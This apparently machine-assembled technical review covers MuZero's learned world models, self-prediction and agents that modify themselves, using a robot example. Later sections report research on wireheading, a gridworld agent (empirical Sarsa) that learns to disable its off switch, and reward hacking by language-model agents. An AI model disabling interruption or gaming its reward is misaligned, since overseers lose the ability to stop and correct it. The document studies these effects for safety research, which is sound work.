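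(proper value-equivalence error)² ≤ a · b · (average loss)

where a = γᴷ(g + γⁿ)/(1 − γⁿ) and b = a + K + 2. If the loss falls to zero, so does the error.

The constants are large, however. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, K = 5 and n = 5, the product ab is about 18,000 even when g is at its minimum of 1. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the value error is below about 13.5. The bound also covers only π and averages over the states that π visits, so the error in rarely visited states can be larger.

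The derivation's first step also hides a bias that appears when outcomes are random. Suppose rushing damages the robot's arm half the time, and afterwards a sound arm is worth 10 and a damaged one 0. A model that correctly draws "sound" or "damaged" at random will disagree with the recorded outcome half the time, for an average squared error of 50. A model that always predicts a state worth 5 has an average squared error of only 25. The loss therefore favours the model that leaves out the uncertainty over the one that describes it correctly. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it can only produce the single state, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to future work. That state has the right average value, but it represents neither a sound arm nor a damaged one, so a planner looking ahead from it can't plan to repair the arm only if it is damaged.

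### Checking the model against the real environment

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether trained MuZero models are value equivalent. They chose three deterministic tasks in which the agent can observe everything relevant, because MuZero was designed for this setting. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 for a million steps on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout, though their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout. They saved each agent's networks at several points during training.

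The model's error was measured by comparing two discounted sums of rewards for the same state and sequence of h actions. One is the sum the actions really earn, and the other is the sum the model predicts when unrolled along them. The error for a policy is the gap between the two sums after each is averaged over the action sequences the policy would choose. Neither sum uses the value network, so the error comes only from the representation and dynamics functions.

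He et al. first tested each model on the agent's own behaviour policy, the policy that results from running the search. They looked up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, as far as the models had been unrolled in training. Predictions one or a few steps ahead were almost exact, but errors grew steadily with the horizon in all three tasks. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

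They then tried every possible action sequence of length 8 in Cart Pole and length 4 in the other two tasks, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined. The pattern seemed to grow clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less random.

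Many of those sequences are ones that no sensible policy would choose, so He and colleagues ran a further experiment using only policies that the agents had followed. They took the model from one point in an agent's training and used it to evaluate the same agent's policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies, so a search with those models could miss them. The effect was hard to see in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Extending the horizon to 50 steps made errors much larger in all three tasks and made the mismatch between models and policies from different points in training more pronounced.

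### How the prior keeps the search on familiar ground

These errors need not hurt the agent's play if the search avoids the places where the model is wrong. To test whether the policy prior steers the search away from them, He and colleagues ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, calling the second version free search. They also replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model, so that good planning had to come from the model, and repeated everything with the true environment in place of the model.

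In the version He and colleagues published in 2024, free search with the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than with the true environment, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, planning improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the true environment. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never beat the prior.

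The planning results differ in a preprint version of the paper, where free search had some success in Breakout. In Lunar Lander, where the search looked only 4 steps ahead instead of 128, the learned model did not support planning, and a well-trained prior did as well as planning with the true environment. The Cart Pole results agree across the two versions, so they are the safest to rely on.

An uninformative prior normally only slows a search down, and more simulations make up for it. This roughly held when the search used the true environment. With the learned model, the gap between the uninformative and learned priors didn't close quickly as simulations increased, except in Breakout. He and colleagues looked for the reason in Cart Pole, using models from 2,000 steps into training. Under the learned prior, the search stayed closer to the actions that the prior favoured, and the model's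 errors along the simulated paths were smaller. The prior had learned to imitate the agent's behaviour, where the model was most accurate, so it kept the search where the model was reliable.

He and colleagues therefore speculate that MuZero may succeed less because planning finds new policies than because the model's structure gives the program a richer way to represent values and policies.

The experiment was harder on the model than normal use, because MuZero ordinarily relies on its value network to evaluate what lies beyond the search tree. The tasks were also small and deterministic. He and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to programs that add training losses, such as losses for reconstructing the observation or keeping latent states consistent over time. They suggest that these losses may help a model generalise when data are scarce.

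### Longer searches and the use of planning

The Go results look better for the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches equivalent to about 0.1 seconds per move, then let the trained program search for up to 10 seconds. It still matched AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules. This shows that a MuZero model can support searches a hundred times longer than those it trained with, but not that search without the prior would work in Go, since these searches used it. In Atari, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the program played well with a single simulation, which amounts to choosing moves from the prior.

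Planning seems to matter more during training than during play afterward. In Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and removed the search. The agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In another test, agents that ran more simulations per move during training improved faster, though even six simulations, fewer than the game's eight actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. Hamrick and colleagues similarly concluded that planning helps mainly by producing better data and training targets. In most of the domains they studied, planning at test time added little to the policy prior.

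A program can therefore play well even if its model is inaccurate about unfamiliar behaviour. Later programs still build on MuZero. *OptionZero* (2025), which plans with learned options (courses of action that last several steps), cites successes across a wide range of domains. Good scores alone don't show whether a later program's model is accurate about policies its agent never followed.

### What the latent states contain

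Even accurate reward predictions wouldn't show what the latent states represent, so in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network trained to reconstruct the observation from the latent state. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. For the Atari games, they also added a loss that pulls each unrolled latent state towards the one computed from the real observation. The decoder and the extra loss may have led the networks to store details that plain MuZero would omit, though they had no consistent effect on how well the agents played.

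The decoder accurately reconstructed board game positions like those from late in training. It did worse on Atari, and its Breakout screens often lacked the ball. An agent can hardly play Breakout without tracking the ball, so the decoder may have had trouble reproducing a few small pixels. Information that a decoder fails to recover may still be in the latent state, in a form the decoder can't read.

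The decoded pictures were worse for positions from early in training, which the latest agents no longer encountered. They also blurred further as the model unrolled. In Atari, the decoded paths drifted from the real ones when the researchers unrolled the model far beyond the five steps used in training. In the board games, they stayed close for whole games, despite some mistakes. This fits the gap that Schrittwieser and colleagues found between Go and Atari.

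Guei and colleagues also decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree. MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the top of the tree, so deeper in the tree the search can place a stone on an occupied point or continue after someone has won. The decoded boards for such nodes were blurry, yet the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game. The model can thus accurately estimate who has won without representing the board clearly, much as value equivalence permits.

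They also explain why planning survives these errors. The search averages many value estimates, which cancels some of the error when the model overestimates some values and underestimates others. This happened in Go, where averaging 15 or 30 steps of estimates brought the error well below that of a single estimate. If the errors average out to zero, a large enough search still finds the best action. That is a strong assumption, because averaging doesn't remove errors that are consistently too high or too low. In Pong, averaging made no difference to the error. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, playing strength fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because the errors had accumulated. The work of He and colleagues suggests caution here, since a larger search has more opportunity to try unlikely actions, where the model is least accurate.

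### Which policies the data cover

In the theory, the designer chooses the set of policies for which the model must be right. For MuZero, the set is roughly what the agent has done recently. The replay buffer widens it somewhat by storing past play, which in Atari means the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves. Exploration widens it too, but MuZero's Atari schedule makes the agent's choices less random as training goes on. When the search gives one action a fifth of its visits and another action the rest, the agent plays the less-visited action 20% of the time at the start of training and about 0.4% of the time in the last quarter.

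Deliberately widening the set of policies can help. Grimm and colleagues stored earlier policies with their estimated value functions, and added a loss that trains MuZero's model to predict those values too. On 57 Atari games with 500 million frames per game, this gave a small but significant improvement in the median score for a version of MuZero without a replay buffer. They note that a replay buffer may bring some of the same benefit. The stored policies are all ones the agent has followed, so even this version provides no direct evidence about behaviour the agent has never tried.

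How much the assembly robot's model learns about damage therefore depends on the robot's own habits. Suppose the robot has learned to be careful and now rushes on one step in a hundred, at random. A run of five rushes, enough to fill one of MuZero's training windows, then occurs about once in ten billion windows. If damage builds up only over several rushes in a row, the training data will contain almost no examples of it. The model can leave out this damage with almost no increase in its loss. As long as the robot's habits stay the same, its policy prior will rarely lead the search to action sequences where the omission matters.

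## Does the model represent the agent's own future behaviour?

The robot's habits determine which errors in its model go uncorrected, but the model doesn't have to describe those habits. MuZero's dynamics function takes the action as an input, so it can predict what follows if the robot rushes without predicting whether it will. If the function is accurate for both rushing and not rushing, it works as well for a robot that always rushes as for one that never does. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) describes this as the standard design for world models.

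### Where the agent's habits enter

In MuZero, the two outputs, or *heads*, of the prediction function carry information about the agent's behaviour. The policy head gives the policy prior, which predicts what the agent's own search will choose. The value head estimates the return from later behaviour but does not specify what that behaviour is.

The policy head can reasonably be considered a model of the agent. Zhu notes that a policy can be viewed as an "action model", which predicts actions from the history and the task. The policy head also makes these predictions in imagined states, at every node of the search tree. Its predictions can be wrong, because the search may select a different action, and further training then corrects them.

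Other agents make more use of such predictions. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy and value networks entirely on trajectories imagined in its world model. The current policy chooses the actions in those trajectories, so every imagined future includes the agent's behaviour. The survey also warns that if the model is inaccurate in the states the policy reaches, training can favour behaviour that works only inside the model.

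The case against is that none of these predictions describes the agent as something that could be different. When MuZero plays with a single simulation, it acts on the prior, so the supposed prediction is the decision itself. The value head outputs a single number, which can be the same for agents with very different habits. In one version of the assembly robot's task, a repair action costs 1 and restores a damaged arm. One robot rushes one time in ten and never repairs its arm. Another rushes whenever its arm is sound and repairs it whenever it is damaged. With a sound arm, both have a value of 5.79. If the repair kit went missing, the first robot's value would stay the same and the second's would fall to 2, but this difference can't be inferred from the value of 5.79 alone.

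MuZero's value head can't estimate the return the robot would get if it became careful tomorrow, because it has no input for a different policy, although some value functions do take the agent's parameters as an input. A planner could instead feed a careful robot's actions into the dynamics function, but He and colleagues found that the model becomes less accurate as a policy departs from the one that collected the data. So MuZero predicts its own behaviour in the states it simulates, but it has no general description of itself that it could vary.

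### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of world model by what they predict. An *environment model* predicts future observations for any sequence of future actions. An *agent model* predicts future actions for any sequence of future observations. A *joint model* takes no inputs and predicts the actions and observations that the agent and environment will produce together.

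Each type of model has its own smallest set of states. Two histories share a state if they lead to the same predictions about everything the model has to predict. The three models predict different things, so they group histories differently. A state that is enough to predict observations may not be enough to predict the agent's next action.

Baltieri and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin and two actions. Action 0, *reset*, tosses the coin again, and action 1, *hold*, leaves it as it is. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the coin, 0 or 1, which is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, say 0.1.

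After a reset and a reading of 1, the odds that the coin shows 1 are 9 to 1. Each further hold multiplies the odds by 9 if the reading is 1 and divides them by 9 if it is 0, so ten holds that all read 1 give different odds from nine. They also give different predictions, because the next reading after a hold is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability that the coin shows 1. The agent could hold any number of times, so an exact environment model needs infinitely many states.

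Now suppose that a simple controller with three memory modes chooses the actions. In mode α it resets and moves to β. In β it holds, and then moves to γ if the reading was 1 or back to α if it was 0. In γ it holds once more and returns to α. It never holds more than twice in a row, so only five situations ever arise:

- mode α, where the next action is a reset and the old odds no longer matter;
- mode β after a reading of 1, with p = 0.9;
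- mode β after a reading of 0, with p = 0.1;
- mode γ after readings of 1 and 1, with p ≈ 0.988;
- mode γ after readings of 0 and 1, with p = 0.5.

The joint model therefore needs five states. The agent model needs three, one for each mode.

The example also shows why knowing the state of the environment isn't enough to predict the agent. Suppose the readings after a reset and a hold are 1 and then 0. The odds are back to even, and the controller is in mode α, so it resets. If the readings are 0 and then 1, the odds are also even, but the controller is in mode γ, so it holds. An environment model puts the two histories in the same state, even though the controller acts differently after each.

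### A model that covers only what the agent does

Baltieri and colleagues also define a *support-restricted* environment model, which predicts observations only for *supported* actions, meaning those the agent has a nonzero probability of taking at that point. For any other action, the model outputs a failure symbol and moves to a sink state, where it stays.

| Model in the coin example | What it predicts | States |
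|---|---|---|
| Environment | Readings, for any future actions | Infinitely many |
| Agent | Actions, for any future readings | 3 |
| Joint | Actions and readings together | 5 |
| Support-restricted environment | Readings, for supported actions only | 5 + sink |
| Support-restricted agent | Actions, for possible readings only | 3 + sink |

The restriction makes no difference to the agent model's three ordinary states because a noisy sensor can produce any sequence of readings.

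The main theorem is that the joint model determines the support-restricted environment model. Suppose two histories lead to the same probabilities for every future sequence of actions and observations. The probability of an observation after a supported action is the joint probability of the action and observation divided by the probability of the action, so it is the same after both histories. The same argument applies at every later step. The restricted model therefore never needs more states than the joint model, apart from the sink.

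The restricted model can need fewer states because it doesn't have to predict how often the agent takes each supported action. It represents only which actions the agent might take in each situation. For the coin, this reduces the model from infinitely many states to six.

The infinite number of states matters less than it may seem, for two reasons. First, most of the states are nearly identical. After two, three or four readings of 1 in a row, the predicted chance of another 1 is 0.890, 0.899 and 0.900 respectively, so a model that stopped counting at four would rarely be far wrong. Second, the restriction depends on probabilities of exactly zero. If the controller had even a one-in-a-million chance of holding again after γ each time, every number of holds would be possible, and an exact restricted model would again need infinitely many states.

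### What habits do to a latent state

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's own experience may represent the process that the agent and the environment produce together, rather than the environment's full dynamics. They show this for exact, minimal models and leave trained networks to future work.

Networks probably show a similar effect. Their policies rarely give any action a probability of exactly zero, but a network can neglect action sequences that are rare in its data, much as an exact model can neglect impossible ones.

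Suppose an engineer inspects the assembly robot's model and finds only a few simple latent states. The bench may be simple, or the robot may have behaved so regularly that most of what could happen there never did. In the second case, the robot's habits have shaped the model, but no part of the latent state represents them. Their effect is that the model fails to make some distinctions, such as between an arm that has survived two rushes in a row and one that has survived five.

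A trained dynamics function also lacks the failure symbol, so it returns a next latent state and a reward for any action, even one the robot has never taken in that situation. Nothing in the output marks the prediction as a guess. If the robot's policy changes, the model may become wrong without warning.

Baltieri and colleagues suggest that researchers who try to interpret a network should first ask what its latent state describes. Researchers have already searched transformers for beliefs about the environment, and they could use the same methods to look for a network's beliefs about itself or its interaction with the environment. The coin example suggests comparing two histories that leave the environment in the same state but lead the agent to act differently. If the latent state differs between them, it contains information about the agent as well as the environment. MuZero's latent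 state would probably differ, because its policy head has to predict the agent's choice from it.

### Giving the model the policy as an input

Some designers deliberately include the agent's behaviour in the model. Han and Yilmaz add a head that infers the action from the predicted change in the world. This makes the model more sensitive to the effects of actions, but inferring which action was taken is different from predicting which one the agent will choose. *SG-WAM* (2026) jointly trains a robot to generate actions and to predict how its policy's internal state will change after a given sequence of actions. That is closer to predicting its own behaviour, but the designers remove the predictor after training, so the robot can't use it to plan.

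A more direct approach is to give the model information about the policy it is being used to evaluate. *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for offline learning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of recordings made by several policies. This can help because a model with limited capacity will make some errors, and where they do the least harm depends on which situations the policy leads to. For example, a two-legged robot needs accurate predictions about folding both legs at once if it jumps, but about moving them alternately if it runs. With enough capacity, a single accurate model would be best for every policy, since the true effect of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it.

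This follows from a bound on the gap between a policy's true value and its value in the model:

value gap ≤ 2γR/(1 − γ)² · (average transition error in the states and actions the policy visits)

Here R is the largest possible reward. Errors in states the policy never visits don't affect the bound, but the bound is loose. For the assembly robot, where γ is 0.9 and R is 2, the multiplier is 360, so an average error of 1% could allow a value gap of 3.6.

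In Chen and colleagues' method, a recurrent network compresses the trajectory so far into a vector, the *policy embedding*. The model then predicts the next state from the current state, the action and this embedding. An extra loss requires a decoder to reconstruct the agent's actions from the current state and the embedding, so the embedding has to contain information about how the agent behaves.

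In tests on simulated robots, with values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy-conditioned model's average error in estimating a policy's value across three tasks was 0.21, compared with 0.51 for a standard model. The models were also used to pick the best of 20 versions of a policy saved near the end of training. On a scale where 0% is the average version and 100% is the best one, the policy-conditioned model scored 71.7% and the standard model 11.5%. Taking the last version scored 30.2%, which was better than using the standard model. The best rival method, which reweights the recorded data instead of learning a model, scored 59.4%.

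Part of the improvement came from the network's architecture. A standard model with the same kind of recurrent cells had an error of 0.37, and the policy-conditioned model without the reconstruction loss did about as well, at 0.36. So most of the remaining improvement seems to depend on the embedding describing the agent's behaviour. Without the reconstruction loss, the embeddings of similar policies were also scattered at random instead of clustered.

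When Chen and colleagues tested policies increasingly different from a recorded one, the benefit of adapting the model first grew and then shrank. The advantage over the standard model was larger when the recordings came from more varied policies. If every recording came from a careful robot, training would not push the model to learn an embedding that separates careful robots from reckless ones. The analysis also assumes unlimited data from each policy.

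Unlike MuZero's value head, this model can be queried about a different version of the agent by giving it a different embedding. However, its representation of the agent includes only patterns in the agent's actions, not their cause.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes further and drops the separation between agent and environment. Its agents have beliefs about *universes*, which are rules that generate both the agent's actions and its percepts (observations and rewards). Averaging over universes, weighted by their probability, gives two predictions. The *self-model* is the probability of the agent's next action given the history, and the *environment model* is the probability of the next percept given the history and that action.

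The agent updates its beliefs after every percept, as an ordinary Bayesian agent does, but also after each of its own actions. If the robot observes itself rushing, that is evidence about what kind of robot it is, and therefore about what kind of world it is in.

One version of the agent uses its self-model to plan. For each possible action, it adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows if the self-model chooses all later actions, then takes the action with the highest total. The self-model learns from these improved choices, so the next plan assumes better future behaviour. MuZero does something similar when it trains its policy head to imitate its search. If the self-model has learned to predict the actions chosen by k-step planning, planning another k steps on top gives an effective horizon of 2k, and so on.

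The self-model is conditioned on the whole history, so it can also predict that the agent will keep improving. MuZero's policy head describes only how the agent currently tends to act in a given state, so it would not predict that a robot rushing on Monday will have learned to be careful by Thursday.

The theory guarantees that the agent's predictions about itself and the environment become accurate if its initial beliefs give some probability to the true universe. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its initial beliefs, so changing those beliefs to include the behaviour also changes the behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such beliefs exist for an idealised agent. This result provides a standard to compare real systems with, but not a method for building them.

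There is also a parallel with the failure symbol. If the self-model gives an action zero probability, the probability of a percept after the action is undefined, so the agent can't evaluate that action. To consider all its options, the agent must stay slightly uncertain about what it will do.

### When predicting oneself pays

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that if an agent plans optimally and its beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the environment, its self-model has no effect on its choices. Self-prediction can therefore help when the environment contains information about the agent's policy, or when the agent doesn't plan optimally.

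Other agents that resemble or predict the agent are the clearest case. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent believes that its opponent will make the same choice with probability q. The expected reward is then 2q for cooperating and 3 − 2q for defecting, so cooperating is better if q is above 0.75. An agent that treats its own choice as uninformative about its opponent's choice will always defect, because defecting brings 1 more whatever the opponent does.

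Whether the agent should reason like this is disputed. Under causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by what they cause, the agent's choice doesn't affect its copy, so the agent should defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favours evidential decision theory, which also considers what an action reveals, partly because today's predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily separate causes from correlations. But self-prediction is useful even to an agent that rejects evidential reasoning. If the assembly robot's owner sends fragile parts only to robots she expects to be careful, the robot can't predict which parts will arrive without predicting how careful she expects it to be.

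Self-prediction can also help when the environment responds to the agent's policy and not only to its latest action. Suppose an engineer sets the arm's speed limit according to how often the robot rushed last month. A model that receives only the arm's condition and the current action will mispredict the effect of rushing, because that effect depends on the robot's habits. Adding last month's count of rushes to the state fixes this. But to estimate values several months ahead, the planner also has to predict future counts, which depend on what the robot will do. If the engineer inspects the robot's program instead, even a complete record of past actions may not be enough, since the speed limit could change before the robot's behaviour does.

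A plan may depend on the agent's later self to carry it out. Suppose the arm is damaged and repairing it now gives a reward of −2 instead of −1. If the robot will be careful afterwards, a sound arm is worth 10, and repairing is worth −2 + 0.9·10 = 7. If it will rush as soon as the arm is sound and never repair it again, a sound arm is worth 2, and repairing is worth −2 + 0.9·2 = −0.2. Leaving the arm damaged is worth 0, so the robot should repair it only if it will be careful afterwards. A planner that assumes its later self will follow the best plan always repairs the arm, which is a mistake if the later self will rush because it searches less deeply or has learned bad habits.

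MuZero's value head reflects such habits without representing them explicitly. If the robot has always wrecked its arm straight after a repair, the value head learns from the recorded rewards to give a sound arm a low value, and the search correctly rejects the repair. If an engineer then replaced the robot's policy with a careful one but left the value head unchanged, the repair would be worth 7, but a search using the old value would still reject it. Unless some episodes started with a sound arm, the robot would never collect the data needed to correct the error.

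## Can the model predict changes to the agent's own parameters?

When the engineer replaced the robot's policy, its old value estimates became wrong, and its model could not have predicted the replacement. An agent's parameters can change in two ways. Ordinary learning adjusts them in small steps, by a procedure the designer chose. Events in the world can also change them, as when a memory fault corrupts the weights, an engineer edits them, or the agent does something that changes how it later makes decisions, much as a drug can alter a person's behaviour.

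*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) separates learning from modification by defining a policy as a rule that maps the whole history of actions and observations to the next action. A program that learns by a fixed procedure always follows the same rule, because its history determines what it has learned. So an agent doesn't change its policy when Q-learning updates its estimates, but a Mars rover changes its policy if it drives into a rock and damages its computer, because the damaged computer no longer carries out the original rule.

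### Why the loss gives no reason to model the weights

A world model could in principle predict both kinds of change, but MuZero's model is not directly trained to do so. Neither its inputs nor its training targets contain the weights. Training also treats every recorded sequence as coming from the same fixed environment. Learning hardly changes the weights within a five-step training window, so a model that ignores learning predicts almost as well.

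The omission still affects the values. MuZero's value head learns from stored play by several versions of the agent, but no input tells it which version was playing. Suppose half of the assembly robot's stored data for a sound arm comes from an early version that rushed half the time, for a value of 2.73. The other half comes from a later version that always worked carefully, for a value of 10. Training on both pulls the estimate towards the average, about 6.4, which is wrong for both versions. Reanalysis with the latest networks reduces this problem, but the new estimates still describe the current agent and don't account for its future improvement.

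### How a harmful change shows up as a low value

Now suppose the robot's bench has a maintenance port that gives a one-off reward of 3 for plugging in. The port is faulty and overwrites the robot's weights with ones that make it always rush. Plugging in is worth only 3 + 0.9·2 = 4.8, because the overwritten robot wrecks its arm on the next step. A planner whose model includes the reward but not the fault predicts that the robot will keep working carefully, so it estimates 3 + 0.9·10 = 12. This is more than the 10 from working carefully without plugging in, so the robot plugs in.

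The recording then shows a reward of 3 for plugging in, 2 for the single rush, and 0 after that. MuZero's value target for the state just after plugging in is therefore 2, but the model had predicted 10. Once training lowers that prediction, the search assigns plugging in a value of 4.8 and stops choosing it.

The model now leads to the right decision about the port, but it doesn't represent the weights. It would make the same predictions about a port that left the weights alone and instead changed the bench so that any action gave a reward of 2 once and then nothing. What it learned also doesn't apply to other ways of corrupting the weights, such as a bad software update. The robot would have to experience each of these before its values reflected the harm. Someone would also have to restore the original weights after each accident, because a robot that only rushes no longer uses its planner.

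### Three ways to value a change to oneself

Everitt and colleagues study agents that can rewrite themselves deliberately. In their formal model, each action has two parts, which are an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the policy that the agent will follow from the next step on. In a variant, the agent chooses its next *utility function* instead. This is the rule that scores what happens, so it sets the agent's goal. They compare three ways to value an action:

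- hedonistic: E[ u′ + γV(π) ]
- ignorant: E[ u + γV(π) ]
- realistic: E[ u + γV(π′) ]

Here u is the score from the agent's present utility function, and u′ is the score from the one the action installs. Likewise, π is the agent's present policy, and π′ is the one the action installs. V is the value of continuing with the policy in brackets, computed by the same method.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step, so its best action is to install a function that gives everything the highest score. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to play good chess.

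An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will keep its current policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent is indifferent to changes in its policy because those changes don't affect its estimates, so it may damage itself by accident. They say that agents designed as strictly separate from their environment are typically of this type.

A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have. It would not exploit the chess bug, because a version of itself that was satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

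The maintenance port illustrates all three if it also rewrites the robot's goal, so that every step counts as 3 whatever happens.

| Value function | Goal that scores the future | Policy assumed for the future | Plugging in | Working carefully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | New | Present | 30 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 12 | 10 |
| Realistic | Present | New | 4.8 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent starts with any policy that is optimal under the realistic value function, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by its original goal, at least in the situations that actually arise. The utility function doesn't need to penalise self-modification. However, the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each change would do to it, and that its observations don't depend on those changes. They leave open how an agent could learn these effects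 for itself.

### Where a value-equivalent planner fits

Everitt and colleagues don't apply this scheme to learned world models, so the comparison here is an inference from how such planners work.

A value-equivalent planner cannot predict a change to its own parameters before it has experienced one, even if its model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy. The policy "plug in once, then work carefully" has a value of 12 because the robot would earn 12 if it could follow the policy. But the guarantee of optimal planning assumes that the agent keeps following the policy it picked, and a port that overwrites the weights breaks that assumption. More accurate values for more policies don't help. The designer would have to include the weights in the state, or at least whether the port has overwritten them.

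With experience, the planner's estimates move towards the realistic ones because the recorded rewards come from the altered robot. But the planner still can't predict what the altered robot will do, and it corrects its estimates only for changes that have already happened.

The planner can also behave like a hedonistic agent if a change affects the reward signal. If the port made the robot's reward sensor read 3 at every step, the recorded rewards would rise, and training would raise the value assigned to plugging in until it reached 30. Everitt and colleagues call this wireheading and treat it separately from self-modification, because the agent corrupts an input rather than its own goal. For a planner that learns its goal from the recorded rewards, the two have much the same effect.

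### The whisky and gold test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a suite of simple grid tasks, includes a small test of accidental self-modification. In the whisky and gold task, the agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode, and loses 1 for every step. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, but drinking raises its exploration rate, the share of moves it makes at random, to 0.9. The agent receives a signal that shows whether it has drunk the whisky, so it could learn to adapt. The desired behaviour is to walk around the flask.

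In a simplified version, the agent is next to the flask in a corridor, the gold is four steps beyond the flask, and walking around the flask takes two extra steps. Avoiding the whisky takes seven steps and earns 43. Drinking it would earn 50 if the agent could then walk straight to the gold. But a drunk agent that tries to do this moves towards the gold with probability 0.1 + 0.9/4 = 0.325 and away from it with probability 0.225, and otherwise bumps into a wall. If it can't go back past the flask, it needs about 23 moves on average to cover the four steps, so drinking earns about 31.

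Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, and a version of Rainbow that used another update rule, Sarsa. Both rules estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the agent takes there. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, so drinking in the corridor gets a value of 50. Sarsa's target includes the drunken moves. In the experiment, the Q-learning version drank the whisky and earned less, while the Sarsa version learned not to drink it. The test doesn't apply to the paper's other agent, A2C, because it doesn't explore by making random moves at a set rate.

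To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to switch off Rainbow's n-step return, the type of value target that MuZero uses in Atari. They report that with n = 3 the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, so MuZero would probably learn to avoid it too. But it could do so without representing that its moves had become random. Its policy head is trained to match the search rather than the executed moves, so it would still predict a straight walk to the gold in drunk states.

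Leike and colleagues attributed the difference between the two agents to off-policy versus on-policy learning. An on-policy method learns about the policy it follows, while an off-policy method, such as Q-learning, learns about a different one. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this distinction doesn't explain the difference. They extended the Markov decision process with a function that turns the agent's intended policy into the action it executes, which can represent faulty motors, interruptions or damage. Sarsa then has a virtual version, which takes the next action, a′, from the intended policy, and an empirical version, which uses the executed action. Both are on-policy, but only empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky.

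Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid, in which drunken moves tended to lead away from the gold, and trained each algorithm 15 times. They also ran the off-switch task from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which the agent's route to the goal crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button.

| Algorithm | What it learns from | Drinks the whisky? | Disables the off switch? |
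|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best next action | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Intended next action | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Executed next action | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Total reward of whole policies | No | Yes |

The result also depends on which action the designer records. If the data contain the drunk agent's intended moves instead of the executed ones, the whisky's effect becomes part of the environment's dynamics, because after drinking, an attempt to step towards the gold often fails. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would then learn to avoid the flask. A world model trained on executed moves can predict every step correctly and still contain nothing about drunkenness. A model trained on intended moves would have to learn that movement becomes unreliable after drinking, but it might represent this as a property of the floor rather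 than of the agent.

Later versions of the test use language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the grid and told them only which symbol represented them and which moves they could make. They describe the whisky task as nearly solved, with mean scores between 43.8 and 47.9 against an estimated maximum of about 45. This is weak evidence about self-modification, because an exploration rate is a setting of a learning algorithm, and Çağatan and Zhao don't explain how it applied to a language model. The model with the highest score may even have sometimes drunk the whisky and then walked to the gold normally, which would be unlikely if nine in ten of its moves were random.

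A high score also doesn't show why an agent behaved well. In the off-switch task, one model scored well for not resisting interruption, but its reasoning shows that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), a language-model agent has to learn about the whisky from experience because the task description calls it an "item" worth 5 and doesn't mention random moves.

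### When the environment can overwrite an ideal agent

The theoretical agent AIXI has the same limitation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI treats its policy as fixed and assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite it. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who acts on the game from outside. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, AIXI would be an ignorant agent.

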